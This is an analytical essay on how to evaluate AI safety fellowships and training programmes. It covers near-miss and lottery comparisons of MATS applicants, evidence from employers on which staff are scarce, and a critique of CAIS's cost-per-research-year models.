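The closest study to these in the community around AI safety is *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees* (Fodor and Tidmarsh, 2024), which surveyed people before an effective altruism conference in Australia and again six months later. It compared 38 people who attended with 40 who didn't, most of whom Fodor and Tidmarsh reached through the conference's mailing list and social media. Both researchers were on the organising committee, so they were evaluating their own event.

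Fodor and Tidmarsh found no significant effect on 19 of their 20 measures, which included friendships in the movement, views on the importance of AI risk, and applications for jobs. The exception was donations. Attendees gave A$43 more than before and non-attendees gave A$1,263 less, so the conference seemed to have prevented a large drop in giving. Fodor and Tidmarsh think this result is spurious, partly because Australians who donate once a year often do so just before the tax year ends in June. Those donations would appear in the first survey but not the second.

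The design compares the change in one group with the change in the other. This removes any fixed difference between them but assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the conference. The donations result is a good example of how that assumption can fail. Attendees had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement to begin with, while the others had 4.9.

The study was also small. Using a calculator built by Willem Sleegers, a commenter estimated that it had a 22.8% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 on the survey's scales, and that raising this to 80% would take about 200 people per group. The result is reasonable evidence that the conference did not transform the typical attendee, but the study could easily have missed a modest change, and it could also have missed large changes in a few people. A member of the team that supports these conferences replied that much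 of their value probably comes from a handful of people who change their plans. If the conference transformed one attendee in 50, there would be a 46% chance that a random sample of 38 contained no such person.

Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest that a larger conference could take about 60 borderline applicants and admit half of them at random. This would make the groups comparable, but with only 30 people in each, the study would be even smaller than theirs.

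### Can selectors tell applicants apart?

Near-miss comparisons work best when selectors can't distinguish the last person they accept from the first one they reject. Thomas-Walters thinks this roughly describes selectors for AI safety fellowships, and cites *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023). It reports ratings from an anonymous senior colleague of LawrenceC, who listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021, all already motivated by AI safety. The colleague rated each person on a ten-point scale, once for how promising they had seemed at the meeting and once for how promising they seemed at the time of rating.

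The average change was 0.05 points, so the first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the standard deviation was 1.37 points, which is large given that most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked most promising had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

This is weak evidence about fellowships. The colleague guessed the original ratings from memory, years later, and warned against taking the numbers too seriously. An impression from one meeting also differs from an application score, which may draw on references, tests and interviews. But hindsight probably made the remembered ratings more accurate than the actual first impressions were.

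*Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned analysis, covers MATS's summer 2026 admissions, in which about 2,200 people applied and about 120 got offers. A central score decided who reached the final stage, where mentors ranked the applicants to their own projects. A companion page, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, covers 791 finalists for empirical research, of whom mentors ranked 147. In random pairs of one ranked and one unranked finalist, the ranked one has the higher central score 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

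The mentors agreed only moderately with the central score, which suggests that many finalists with similar scores got different decisions. This moderate agreement doesn't show whether the mentors or the score better predicted who would become a researcher.

### Mentors and panels

Kidd objected that good mentors are scarcer than good fellows, and that MATS's volunteers would not accept people they hadn't chosen. This is a serious obstacle to a lottery. Thomas-Walters replied that a study of past applicants would not require mentors to accept anyone.

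The mentors' role affects which cutoff such a study should use. Passing MATS's central cutoff only gives an applicant a chance of a place. If it raises that chance from zero to 10%, a fellowship that improves an outcome by 10 percentage points would produce a jump of only 1 point at the cutoff, and detecting an effect a tenth of the size takes about 100 times as many people. Comparing the last person each mentor accepted with the first one the same mentor rejected would be much better. A cohort has about 100 mentors, so one pair from each would exceed the 82 people per group needed to detect a 20-point effect. However, many mentors take only one or two fellows, so the last person accepted may also be the mentor's clear favourite.

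Another commenter, who hires technical staff in industry, doubted that application scores mean the same thing from one panel to the next. In one failed hiring round, the panellists had different ideas of what made a strong candidate, but the final scores didn't show this. Volunteer mentors with different research interests might disagree even more. MATS's summer 2026 cohort was its first with a central review, so scores from earlier rounds may not be comparable.

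An evaluator can deal with much of this by comparing people only within the same panel and round, as in the mentor pairs. Random disagreement between panellists is not a problem in itself, since it makes the choice between two similar applicants more like a lottery. But the comparison can mislead if a panel decides close cases using information missing from its scores, such as a private recommendation. The commenter suggested checking how far apart two panellists' scores for the same application are, and asking panellists to write down separately what they are looking for. Programmes could do both without data on applicants' later careers.

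Someone who works with ML4Good pointed out that some cutoffs aren't arbitrary. A camp with room for 25 people may admit only 15 because only 15 meet its standard. A discontinuity design can still use a fixed standard if applicants just above and below it are similar, and the same commenter expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates.

### Exceptional fellows

A harder problem is that comparing the 15th and 16th candidates may not capture most of a camp's value. If that value comes mostly from the best three participants, as this commenter believes, a near-miss study would have no rejected applicants comparable to them.

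Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to borderline applicants. She added that a funder deciding whether to expand a fellowship from 60 places to 70 needs an estimate of its effect on applicants near the cutoff, though this estimate is less useful for deciding whether the fellowship should exist.

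Her reply is convincing if the outcome is getting a job in the field, but less so if a few people achieve far more than everyone else. Suppose a fellowship raises each of its 60 fellows' chances of an ordinary career in AI safety by 10 percentage points, which adds six careers. If one of the 60 will achieve as much as 100 ordinary researchers, and the fellowship raises that person's chance of entering the field by only 6 points, it adds the equivalent of another six careers. A near-miss study would not detect this second half of the fellowship's effect.

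The objection also depends on selectors being able to spot exceptional people in advance. The ML4Good commenter thinks they can, and couldn't recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted ending up in the top tenth. LawrenceC's anonymous colleague had the opposite experience with the two best people on the list. If selectors often miss exceptional people, some will be among the applicants they narrowly rejected, but any one study would probably include too few of them to measure.

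### Time

Kidd's main objection was that little time was left, so the results would come too slowly and even a slightly worse cohort could waste the best mentors' time. He also doubted that the answer would be worth much, although he thought it might help in comparing fellowships with academic grants and other ways of spending the money. The commenter who had proposed randomising a round replied that the results could also show *how* MATS helps. For example, fellows might get more jobs than applicants who lost the draw, but not better ones, or fewer of them might go on to make AI more capable.

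Urgency is a good reason not to wait for new cohorts, but the comparison can use old ones. Anyone who received a decision before June 2025 has already passed the 18-month mark. The unsigned analysis of MATS uses application data from five cohorts, mentors' evaluations, and alumni publications, so much of the material probably exists. The main missing information is what the rejected applicants did next. One commenter suggested paying them $50 each to answer a survey. For 300 people that would cost $15,000, the same as one summer fellow's stipend.

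Looking back would also suit MATS's stated aim of getting people into the field faster. An evaluator could measure how many months each person took to find a first full-time role, as well as who has a job after 18 months. If fellows and near misses all found roles within three years, but the fellows found theirs six months sooner, a single check at three years would show no effect.

Retrospective studies are easier to manipulate. A programme could analyse its own data privately and publish the results only if it liked them. Thomas-Walters recommends that programmes publicly post dated definitions and analysis plans before anyone sees the results. The people who classify the jobs should also not know who was a fellow, since they might judge unclear cases in fellows' favour.

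Applicants gave their information for an admissions decision, not for research into their careers. She therefore thinks programmes need either fresh consent or a documented legal justification, and should remove names before the analysis. Future application forms could include a checkbox for this consent.

### Is a lottery fair?

Some commenters thought it savage to let a lottery decide who gets a flagship fellowship at a critical point in their career, since the year's best applicant could lose. Another replied that the ranking of the strongest applicants is mostly noise, so a lottery could be fairer than pretending to know who is best, if the programme explained the rules in advance. Applicants who lost could receive a certificate saying they had been good enough to enter the draw.

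Both concerns are easier to address if the lottery covers only borderline applicants. MATS could let mentors fill 80 of its 120 places as usual and ask willing mentors to name two acceptable candidates for each of the other 40. No mentor would have to supervise someone they didn't want, and the best applicants would still get places. But the study would provide no evidence about the best applicants. If mentors have strong preferences even between their last two candidates, as Kidd believes, too few might volunteer.

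### When rejected applicants go elsewhere

All these designs compare fellows with rejected applicants, who often do another fellowship instead. About a fifth of the alumni in Clay's data had done more than one fellowship. The share who find another place could well be higher among strong applicants who were narrowly rejected.

In the lottery example, 70% of winners and 60% of losers ended up in the field. Suppose that half of the losers joined a second fellowship that also gave them a 70% chance. For the average to be 60%, the other half must have had a 50% chance. The first fellowship therefore adds 20 points compared with no fellowship, but the measured difference is only 10 because half of the losers joined an equally good programme. If all of them had, the measured difference would have been zero.

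That estimate is still the right one for an applicant deciding how much it matters to get into this particular programme, but it could mislead a funder thinking of closing the programme. If the second fellowship is full, every rejected applicant who gets into it takes a place from somebody else. Closing the first programme would therefore leave 100 fewer people with any fellowship. If they resembled the people in the example, the field would lose 20 careers instead of the 10 that the study suggests.

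Even perfect studies would not prevent the double counting of people who pass through several programmes. Suppose someone needs both a BlueDot course and a place at MATS to enter the field. Perfect studies would show that each programme added one career, so adding the results would count that person twice.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, offers templates for rejection letters that direct people to other opportunities and help them improve. If the letters work, more narrowly rejected applicants will enter the field, which will narrow the gap between them and accepted applicants and make the fellowship look less effective.

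An evaluator should record every other programme that each applicant attended, before and after the decision. Dropping the narrowly rejected applicants who found another fellowship would not help, because they were probably the strongest and keenest of the group. Estimating the effect of the whole pipeline would require people who had no access to any of it, and a programme's rejected applicants are a poor source of such people.

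## Evidence from employers on which people are scarce

Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones shows how a programme affected the applicants, but not how it affected their employers. If a fellow gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone just as good, even a perfect study of this kind would count an extra career. Benjamin Todd illustrates this replacement problem with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If that surgeon hadn't taken the job, another surgeon probably would have, and would have saved many of the same people.

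A placement therefore adds someone to the field only if that person would not have got there anyway and the employer had nobody equally good to hire instead. Suppose a programme reports 50 placements:

- If none of the 50 would have entered the field without it, and the employers would have left all the posts empty, it has added 50 people.
- If 35 of them would have got there anyway, and the posts would still have been empty, it has added 15.
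- If every employer turned away an equally good candidate, who then left for other work, it has added nobody.

In the last case, it matters that the runners-up left the field. If a runner-up instead takes another AI safety job that would have stayed empty, the field gains a person. So the answer depends less on any one job than on whether the field has more suitable people than jobs. The runner-up may well also be a close substitute for the person hired. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* argues that the next-best candidate would probably have similar values and skills.

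### Too few people to supervise

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organisations from its knowledge of the field, aiming for a mix of AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most interviews were about technical work. Teichman analysed the interviews himself and presents the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

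The main finding was that technical organisations have too few senior people who can supervise juniors. Money doesn't solve this quickly, because each senior researcher can mentor only so many people well.

A team with two senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors has room for six juniors, whether the fellowships produce 20 suitable candidates or 40. Training more juniors might improve the six it hires, but it wouldn't make room for a seventh. Hiring a third senior researcher would let the team take on three more juniors, so it would grow by four people.

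Employers in this position look for people who need little supervision, and rely heavily on having worked with a candidate before or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. Some large organisations, however, had room for more staff but couldn't get the headcount approved. The leading AI companies mostly choose their own engineers for jobs building safety measures into products, so a fellowship graduate has little chance of getting one.

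Interviewees expected AI to further reduce their organisations' need for junior technical staff within two to five years. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, but junior ones often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. Over the same period, the organisations expected to need more people with strategic judgement, "research taste" (a sense of which questions are worth pursuing) and the ability to direct AI systems. For now they still mostly want what MATS calls Iterators, who run experiments on an existing research agenda. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years.

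The forecast deserves less weight than the description of current hiring. The categories come from *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, an earlier MATS study based on 31 interviews. When a reader asked how well that study's predictions had held up, the reply was that MATS hadn't formally checked them, but that they seemed directionally right.

MATS also has an interest in the answers, since it trains mostly junior researchers and asked for donations in the same post. The shortage of supervisors is more believable because a shortage of juniors would have suited MATS better. The claim that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring is more convenient for MATS.

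### A review of the shortages

Weronika Żurek covered more kinds of work in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. In late April 2026, Żurek collected every post and document they could find from roughly the previous three years about hiring and training in the field. They filled some of the gaps using conversations with people in various jobs and five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff.

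| Type of work | What Żurek found | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Many juniors, but too few senior researchers and research managers | MATS's interviews, supported by research from BlueDot |
| AI security | High demand and very few training programmes | Nearly half of AI companies' posts on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for security skills |
| Policy and governance | Probably too few experienced political operators and people with both technical and policy skills | A 2023 post and unpublished data |
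| Operations and field-building | Hard to fill, especially at senior level | Forum posts, interviews and unpublished data |
| Grantmaking | Only 30 to 60 people worldwide | Posts by current and former grantmakers |
| Leading and founding organisations | Probably too few leaders, but no solid evidence about founders | Anecdotes |

Żurek's figure of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows graduating in 2026 probably comes from the same source as the one 80,000 Hours cites, since Kairos and Constellation gave the same range in April.

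Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to research that Żurek had not yet published. Pivotal, which runs one of them, puts its own acceptance rate at about 3% and those of similar programmes at 1% to 5%. MATS's rate for summer 2026 was a little over 5%.

These acceptance rates make good people look more plentiful than they are. At a 3% acceptance rate, 2,000 fellows would imply about 67,000 applications, but many people apply to several programmes and AI tools have made applying easier. Żurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which may be because they are running out of good applicants or because they are too strict. Żurek worries that they are too strict, since reviewers have little time for each application and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well.

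The review's biggest weakness is that few organisations publish anything. Żurek relied on Coefficient Giving's staff for much of the material on grantmaking, and on MATS and Ryan Kidd for much of the rest. On the shortage of supervisors, the review mostly repeats Teichman's finding, so it adds little independent support. Żurek found almost nothing public about hiring needs at policy organisations or at funders other than Coefficient Giving, and nothing from incubators about whether they lack good founders. Żurek also acknowledges having been around the field for only four months.

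### Are generalists scarcer than researchers?

Topaz (2026) argued in April that the biggest shortage is now of generalists, who run projects and organisations, recruit staff, make grants or support senior leaders. In August 2025, Christopher Clay's *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* had complained that almost all entry programmes were for researchers.

Part of Topaz's case is that about seven fellowships will train around 300 people for non-research work in 2026, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows. But Topaz also estimates that the field already employs a few hundred people in non-research roles and a few thousand researchers, so fellowships are training people in roughly the same proportions. Those proportions might still be wrong, but the number of fellows isn't evidence that they are.

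The stronger evidence is that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research posts often receive hundreds of applications but only zero to five from qualified people. If that is right, a good generalist is much harder to replace than a good junior researcher. The figures are based on the organisations' own hiring, anecdotes from their networks and conversations with about 30 senior leaders, not on a list of vacancies.

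These findings also depend on what "qualified" means. Topaz's criteria are general competence, strong commitment to the mission and a meaningful knowledge of AI safety. Someone who had spent 20 years running public health programmes might not meet the third, and employers disagree about how much that criterion matters.

*AI safety is maturing* (2026) approached about 20 organisations and obtained seven interviews and one written reply, mainly from field-building and governance groups. Participants disagreed about whether a strong project manager needs a research background to manage researchers. One thought a manager without that background would struggle, while another thought they could learn enough in weeks. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who picked it up in weeks and was very effective. A commenter who had run a small AI safety group was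 sceptical that this could happen often without a lot of individual mentoring.

Not all of the organisations felt a shortage. One leader said that hiring generalists was no longer among their main problems, because a referral had filled their last difficult operations post. Referrals can hide a shortage until the next person leaves. But someone who matches candidates with employers said that about half of the roles they fill in a year are close to operations. The study was written by generalists who are trying to enter the field themselves, and it warns that this inclines them to see a gap. It leaves open the possibility that nobody needs to intervene.

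Kairos and Constellation also had something to gain from the argument, because they used the same post to launch their Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists. Kairos has since expanded, partly because of it. Kairos and Constellation welcomed 27 residents in the summer of 2026. They hope to place most of those who want jobs within 12 months, a target they could miss. Meeting it would be good evidence of a shortage only if the employers would otherwise have struggled to fill those jobs.

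### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), a follow-up to *AI safety is maturing* by the same authors, gives reasons to doubt that an empty post means a lack of suitable people. It draws on 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and talent specialists. Posts stayed empty for months, even though one organisation received 670 applications for a single post and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance.

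If all 20 applicants could do the job, the employer chose to leave it vacant. Seven of the professionals described very cautious hiring, including cases where employers openly preferred an empty post to the risk of a bad hire. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. But one employer found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Perhaps only two or three of the 20 would have passed such a trial. We can't tell from the interviews how many would have, and disappointed applicants have their own reasons to blame the process.

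Employers may also be looking in too few places. Żurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community, apart from organisers in effective altruism. A reader found this astounding because environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades. Żurek agreed that such people exist but said there was no obvious place to find them. Another training programme might not be the cheapest way to solve this recruitment problem.

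The effective altruism movement had the same argument years earlier. In surveys from 2017 and 2018, leaders of its organisations said they would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Yet the organisations hired slowly and turned away people who seemed qualified. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, 80,000 Hours explained that the survey had asked about people the organisations had already found, trained and learned to trust. A new hire might not work out, and finding one takes senior staff time. The person who wrote the question concluded that its framing was probably a mistake.

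One commenter suggested that talent was available but the organisations lacked the capacity to use more of it. Teichman's interviews suggest the same about junior researchers. An employer who says "we can't find people" may mean that nobody good applied, that nobody has time to train new hires, or that managers don't trust their own judgement of outsiders. More graduates would directly help only with the first problem.

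The boldest claim of scarcity comes from an employer trying to recruit. *Coefficient Giving's AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* tells potential applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that hiring one fewer usually leaves that money unspent. This may be true, but an applicant who stays away doesn't necessarily leave a position unfilled. If Coefficient Giving has a good second choice, it loses only the difference between the two candidates.

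### First choice and second choice

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people attending a meeting of effective altruism leaders how much money would make them indifferent between hiring their first-choice and second-choice candidates. It also asked how much would make them indifferent to leaving the post empty.

| Average answer | Junior post | Senior post |
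|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Post filled instead of empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

On these averages, the second choice would have supplied about two-thirds of the value at either level. If each of the 15 people in the second case above had beaten a runner-up of that quality, and the runner-up had then left the field, the 15 would have added the equivalent of five people.

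The proportion is the same for senior posts, which is a little surprising. If senior people are so scarce, the drop from the first candidate to the second should be steeper. But the question was about typical hiring rounds, so the answers may reveal little about rounds that produce no acceptable candidate.

Rethink Priorities warns against relying on the figures. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, some found these questions too hard, and the answers typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Most respondents were not AI safety employers. Respondents also rarely see how their second choices would have done, and a leader who wants to attract applicants has a reason to describe staff as hard to replace. The two-thirds figure is a rough guess, though it is probably closer to the usual case than assuming the runner-up is either useless or just as good as the person hired.

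### Benefits without extra placements

Getting people into the field sooner, which is MATS's main goal, can help even if all of them would have joined eventually. But if other people would have held the same jobs in the meantime, the gain is only the difference in quality.

Fellowships also screen candidates. Teichman's interviewees valued them because they let an employer watch someone work for months. References from professors are much less useful, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 30 people named a stronger CV as a benefit and 21 named a mentor's reference. If a fellowship led employers to hire the better of two finalists for ten junior posts that would otherwise have gone to the weaker one, that would be worth nearly $900,000 at the survey prices above, without adding anyone to the field.

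Screening may not need a whole fellowship. Some of Teichman's interviewees thought three months was too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. A standard written evaluation from each mentor might provide much of the benefit with little extra work. Fellowships also take up the time of mentors, who are already scarce, so if screening is their main benefit, funders should compare them with these alternatives.

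Founders are the best answer to the replacement problem because they create jobs instead of competing for them. According to MATS figures quoted by Żurek, 10% of its pre-2025 alumni founded AI safety organisations. Pivotal says a handful of its 129 alumni have done so. A founder who employs five people might add six to the field, but fewer if those employees leave other safety jobs to join. Żurek guesses that only a few of the organisations founded each year have much impact.

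### How to test for scarcity

Four indicators would be more informative than asking employers what they need:

- Time to fill a post. If research managers take nine months to find and junior researchers take two, that would support MATS's account. A slow process also delays hiring, so employers should record when the first acceptable candidate appeared.
- Readvertised posts. An employer that advertises again because nobody was good enough is giving better evidence than one that is merely slow. Posts that reopen because someone left shouldn't count.
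- The gap between first and second choice. Many employers already set work tests, so they could compare the two finalists' results, ideally marked without names.
- The employer's alternative. When making an offer, the hiring manager could write down what will happen if the candidate refuses: hire the runner-up, advertise again or leave the post empty. Asking at that point avoids the mistake in the older surveys, which asked about people who had already proved themselves.

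Declined offers would provide a check on the last of these, because they reveal what employers really do when they lose their first choice.

Suppose the managers who hired the 50 people in the example had answered this question by saying that 20 of the posts had an equally good runner-up, 20 had a runner-up who was two-thirds as good, and 10 would have stayed empty. If the runners-up all left the field, the placements would be worth about 17 people. If 70% of the 50 would have got there anyway, spread evenly across the three groups, the figure falls to five.

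Pay data would also help show which people are scarce, because in most labour markets employers who can't find people offer more money. Żurek notes that technical jobs in AI safety typically pay better than operations and field-building ones, which is odd if generalists are scarcer. The likely reason is that AI companies bid up technical salaries, so the change in generalists' pay over time would be a better guide to their scarcity than the level.

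Employers hold most of this information. Outsiders could estimate some of it from job boards, by recording how long each advert stays up and whether it is reposted. Coefficient Giving could ask its grantees for the rest, and would be better placed to ask than the training programmes, which have a stake in hearing that their graduates are hard to replace.

Some data on runners-up already exist. *High Impact Professionals' More sharing of top candidates* (2025) describes a directory with more than 200 people whom over 40 organisations, not all of them in AI safety, had nearly hired. High Impact Professionals hadn't heard of anyone getting a job specifically through these listings, but most of the candidates had been added recently and many employers didn't know about them. Someone could check what the AI safety candidates among them are doing a year later. If most have found work in the field,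 it had enough jobs for its runners-up, but if most have given up, there are probably already too few jobs for new graduates at the same level.

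## Models of cost per research year

To judge whether a programme was worth paying for, a funder needs to know how many people it added to the field, how much each one cost, and how soon they will start useful research. Five people might have cost $10,000 each or $1 million each, and they might start next month or in ten years. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does both research and field-building, published models that combine these factors into one number. They still seem to be the most detailed public models of this kind for courses and events. The estimates describe programmes as they were in 2023, and CAIS had already closed one of them.

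The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist who:

- has average ability for a machine learning researcher
- works on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them
- is at the peak of their productivity
- does the work now, not later
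- stays in the AI profession.

A year of work that differs in any of these ways counts for more or less than one QARY. In one of the CAIS estimates, a year of a scientist's time is worth 84 QARYs.

### The calculation

For each participant, the modellers add up the value of research over the next 60 years:

QARYs per participant = *s* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *k*(*t*) d*t*

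Here *s* is the weight for the type of researcher and *a* is ability. The other five can change over time: *h* is time spent on research, *r* is the relevance of the topic, *p* is productivity compared with the person's peak, *d* is the discount for work done later, and *k* is the chance that the person is still in AI. The modellers do the sum once with the programme and once without it. Then

QARYs per $1 million = participants × (QARYs with the programme − QARYs without it) ÷ cost in millions of dollars.

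*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) starts with a made-up programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each graduates in two years, has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and works until year 60. The programme leads them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety, so each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs that would not otherwise exist. The ten students together add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

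The assumption that none of the students would have worked on robustness anyway matters as much as the 1.16. If half of them would have, the result would be 29. Nobody records this share, or the number of fellows who would have entered the field without a fellowship, so someone has to guess both.

### Where the weights come from

The default values came from surveys of people who run such programmes and from the judgement of CAIS staff. The modellers acknowledge that these values are rough. Most began as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought", which the modellers then adjusted to be consistent with one another and to reconcile differences between CAIS staff and outsiders.

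The weights for type of researcher are very uneven. An hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of a scientist's time counts as ten hours of an engineer's or PhD student's, so a professor's hour counts as much as 100 hours from an engineer. One argument for the gap between scientists and PhD students, given in a reply to readers' questions, is that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. That is some evidence for that gap, but it doesn't justify the low weight for engineers, who may do essential work on papers that other people get cited for.

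Students are weighted by their chances of pursuing safety research seriously, entering a top PhD programme and then finding a job at a strong institution. Someone who has just finished a PhD is expected to be worth 0.67 of a scientist. A professor counts as ten scientists, so a 5% chance of becoming one would alone account for 0.5 of that 0.67.

The model's values for ability vary much less. Programmes that take more undergraduates and school pupils are given a lower average ability, but the averages only range from 0.9 to 1.1. PhD students in a university group get 1.5, and everybody at the professional events gets 1. The modellers accept that researchers' achievements may differ by several orders of magnitude, but doubt that anyone could predict these differences so early.

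Relevance reflects CAIS's own view of how much each kind of research matters. Research on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness, and research on stopping AI systems from seeking power counts 100 times as much. To estimate how a programme changes what people work on, the modellers asked practitioners what they believed participants were doing before and after it. They call this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter", and recommend comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

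Productivity and the chance of staying in AI follow assumed curves over a career. The curves are nearly the same for every programme apart from differences in participants' ages, so they have little effect on the rankings.

The discount for time has a much larger effect. In the model, each year of delay makes research 20% less valuable, so a year of research in eight years' time is worth about a sixth of a year today. The modellers argue that new research topics often grow exponentially, and that someone who joins three researchers can change a subject more than someone who joins 300. They suggest that interpretability might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. They also thought a 30% rate was plausible, and that expecting advanced AI soon would be another reason for a high rate. People who think the best safety work will need more advanced models than today's could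 reasonably choose a much lower rate, or even a negative one.

Discounted at 20% a year, a career that runs from year 2 to year 60 is worth about 2.9 years of research today. If it begins in year 8, after a PhD, it is worth about nine months.

### Student programmes

The student model covers four programmes:

- The Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for selected high school students that came with a scholarship.
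- ML Safety Scholars (MLSS), CAIS's own summer course for undergraduates, which it had discontinued.
- A well-funded student group at a top university. This is a composite of real groups, such as Harvard's.
- Stipends that let undergraduates take up research projects on safety.

The modellers added their adjustments in stages. The figures here are QARYs per $1 million:

| Adjustments included | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Stipends |
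|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants only | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Plus type of researcher | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Plus ability and relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Plus productivity, staying in AI and discounting | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The bottom row shows the final result. The last set of adjustments cuts the figures for both the stipends and MLSS by a factor of about 50, so the ratio between them barely changes. The figure for Atlas falls by a factor of about 70 because its participants were still at school, and the student group's falls by only about 20 because some of its members were already doing PhDs.

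The stipends' lead over Atlas deserves more trust than their lead over MLSS. Before the model includes any guesses about careers, the stipends already beat Atlas by 37 to one, because Atlas cost about $80,000 per student and the stipends about $2,000. (The model's intermediate figures imply roughly 110 and 24 students.) All the later adjustments together only double the gap, so Atlas's poor result mostly reflects its cost per student, which anyone with the accounts could check. The stipends' lead over MLSS grows from three to one to 18 to one, so most of that gap comes from guesses about which students would become researchers and what they would study.

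Atlas also had aims beyond technical safety research, and the model doesn't count any benefit from them. Its organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs. The modellers tried to compensate by erring towards optimism about outside programmes, but Atlas still came last.

### A prize, a social and a workshop

For professionals, CAIS modelled three activities at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. These were a prize competition called the Trojan Detection Challenge, a social event and a research workshop. CAIS compared all seven real programmes with two hypothetical baselines, in which a funder pays either a scientist for one year or a PhD student for five years to work on trojans.

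| Programme | QARYs added | Cost | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | 150 | $5,200 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | 360 | $110,000 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 26 | $65,000 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 17 | $50,000 | 340 |
| Baseline: scientist for one year | 84 | $500,000 | 170 |
| Student group | 50 | $350,000 | 140 |
| Baseline: PhD student for five years | 8.7 | $250,000 | 35 |
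| MLSS | 6.4 | $330,000 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 43 | $9,000,000 | 4.7 |

On these figures, a party was about 170 times as cost-effective as paying an outstanding scientist. The modellers did not conclude that CAIS should only hold parties. Parties are hard to scale up, and a funder with a large budget would soon need something else to fund.

The professional programmes do well because the model spreads tiny changes over many people and many years. For the competition, the model assumes that half of the scientists, professors and PhD students who might enter already work on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and half work on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. After the competition, 2% of their research moves to trojans. About half of that 2% was already on trojans, so the average only rises to 5.15. Engineers' research doesn't change.

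No practical survey could detect a change that small. The Australian conference study, with about 40 people in each group, had far too few to do so. If the true change were zero, nearly all the benefit of the social would disappear, and nobody could tell from the data programmes normally collect.

CAIS also modeled hypothetical versions of the programs. In its model, a workshop with $75,000 less prize money would produce 7,000 QARYs per $1 million, about twice as many as the real one. A competition about power-seeking, with $15,000 less in prizes, would produce 9,900 per $1 million, compared with 390 for the real competition about trojans. Most of that improvement comes from CAIS's opinion that power-seeking is ten times as relevant a topic as trojans, so someone who disagreed would get a very different estimate for the same competition.

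### What readers questioned

Several readers were puzzled that one scientist could do 84 research years in a year. A reply explained that the baseline scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic with ten times the relevance, which together give 100 research years. Discounting and slightly below-peak productivity reduce this to 84. The PhD student has the same two advantages but counts as a tenth of a scientist, works at about half their peak productivity, and does much of the work several years later.

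This explains the arithmetic but not the choice of baseline. The ordinary participants in every other row have an ability close to 1, while the baseline funder is assumed to pick a researcher ten times better than average. With an average scientist, the baseline would fall to about 17 QARYs per $1 million, and MLSS would go from far behind to slightly ahead. The finding that MLSS "lags behind" direct funding therefore depends on how well funders can spot exceptional scientists. The evidence on selecting junior researchers gives little reason to be confident that they can do this well, though a scientist with a long record is easier to judge.

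One reader asked where the ability figures came from, and which inputs were evidence and which were CAIS's opinions. Another opened the public code, found every ability setting equal to one, and asked where the baseline's factor of ten was stored. Neither question has a reply under the post. The published figure of 84 only makes sense if the calculation included that factor, but an outsider should be able to find it.

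A third reader examined the NeurIPS social. As far as they could tell, about 103 of 400 attendees in the model increased the relevance of their research by 0.2, which raised the average from 0.206 to 0.257. Other settings in the code implied about 312 attendees. With either number, the estimated gain is around half a QARY per person. CAIS's rough count of attendees included anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The result surprised the reader, who wondered whether CAIS knew of a valuable collaboration that had started there.

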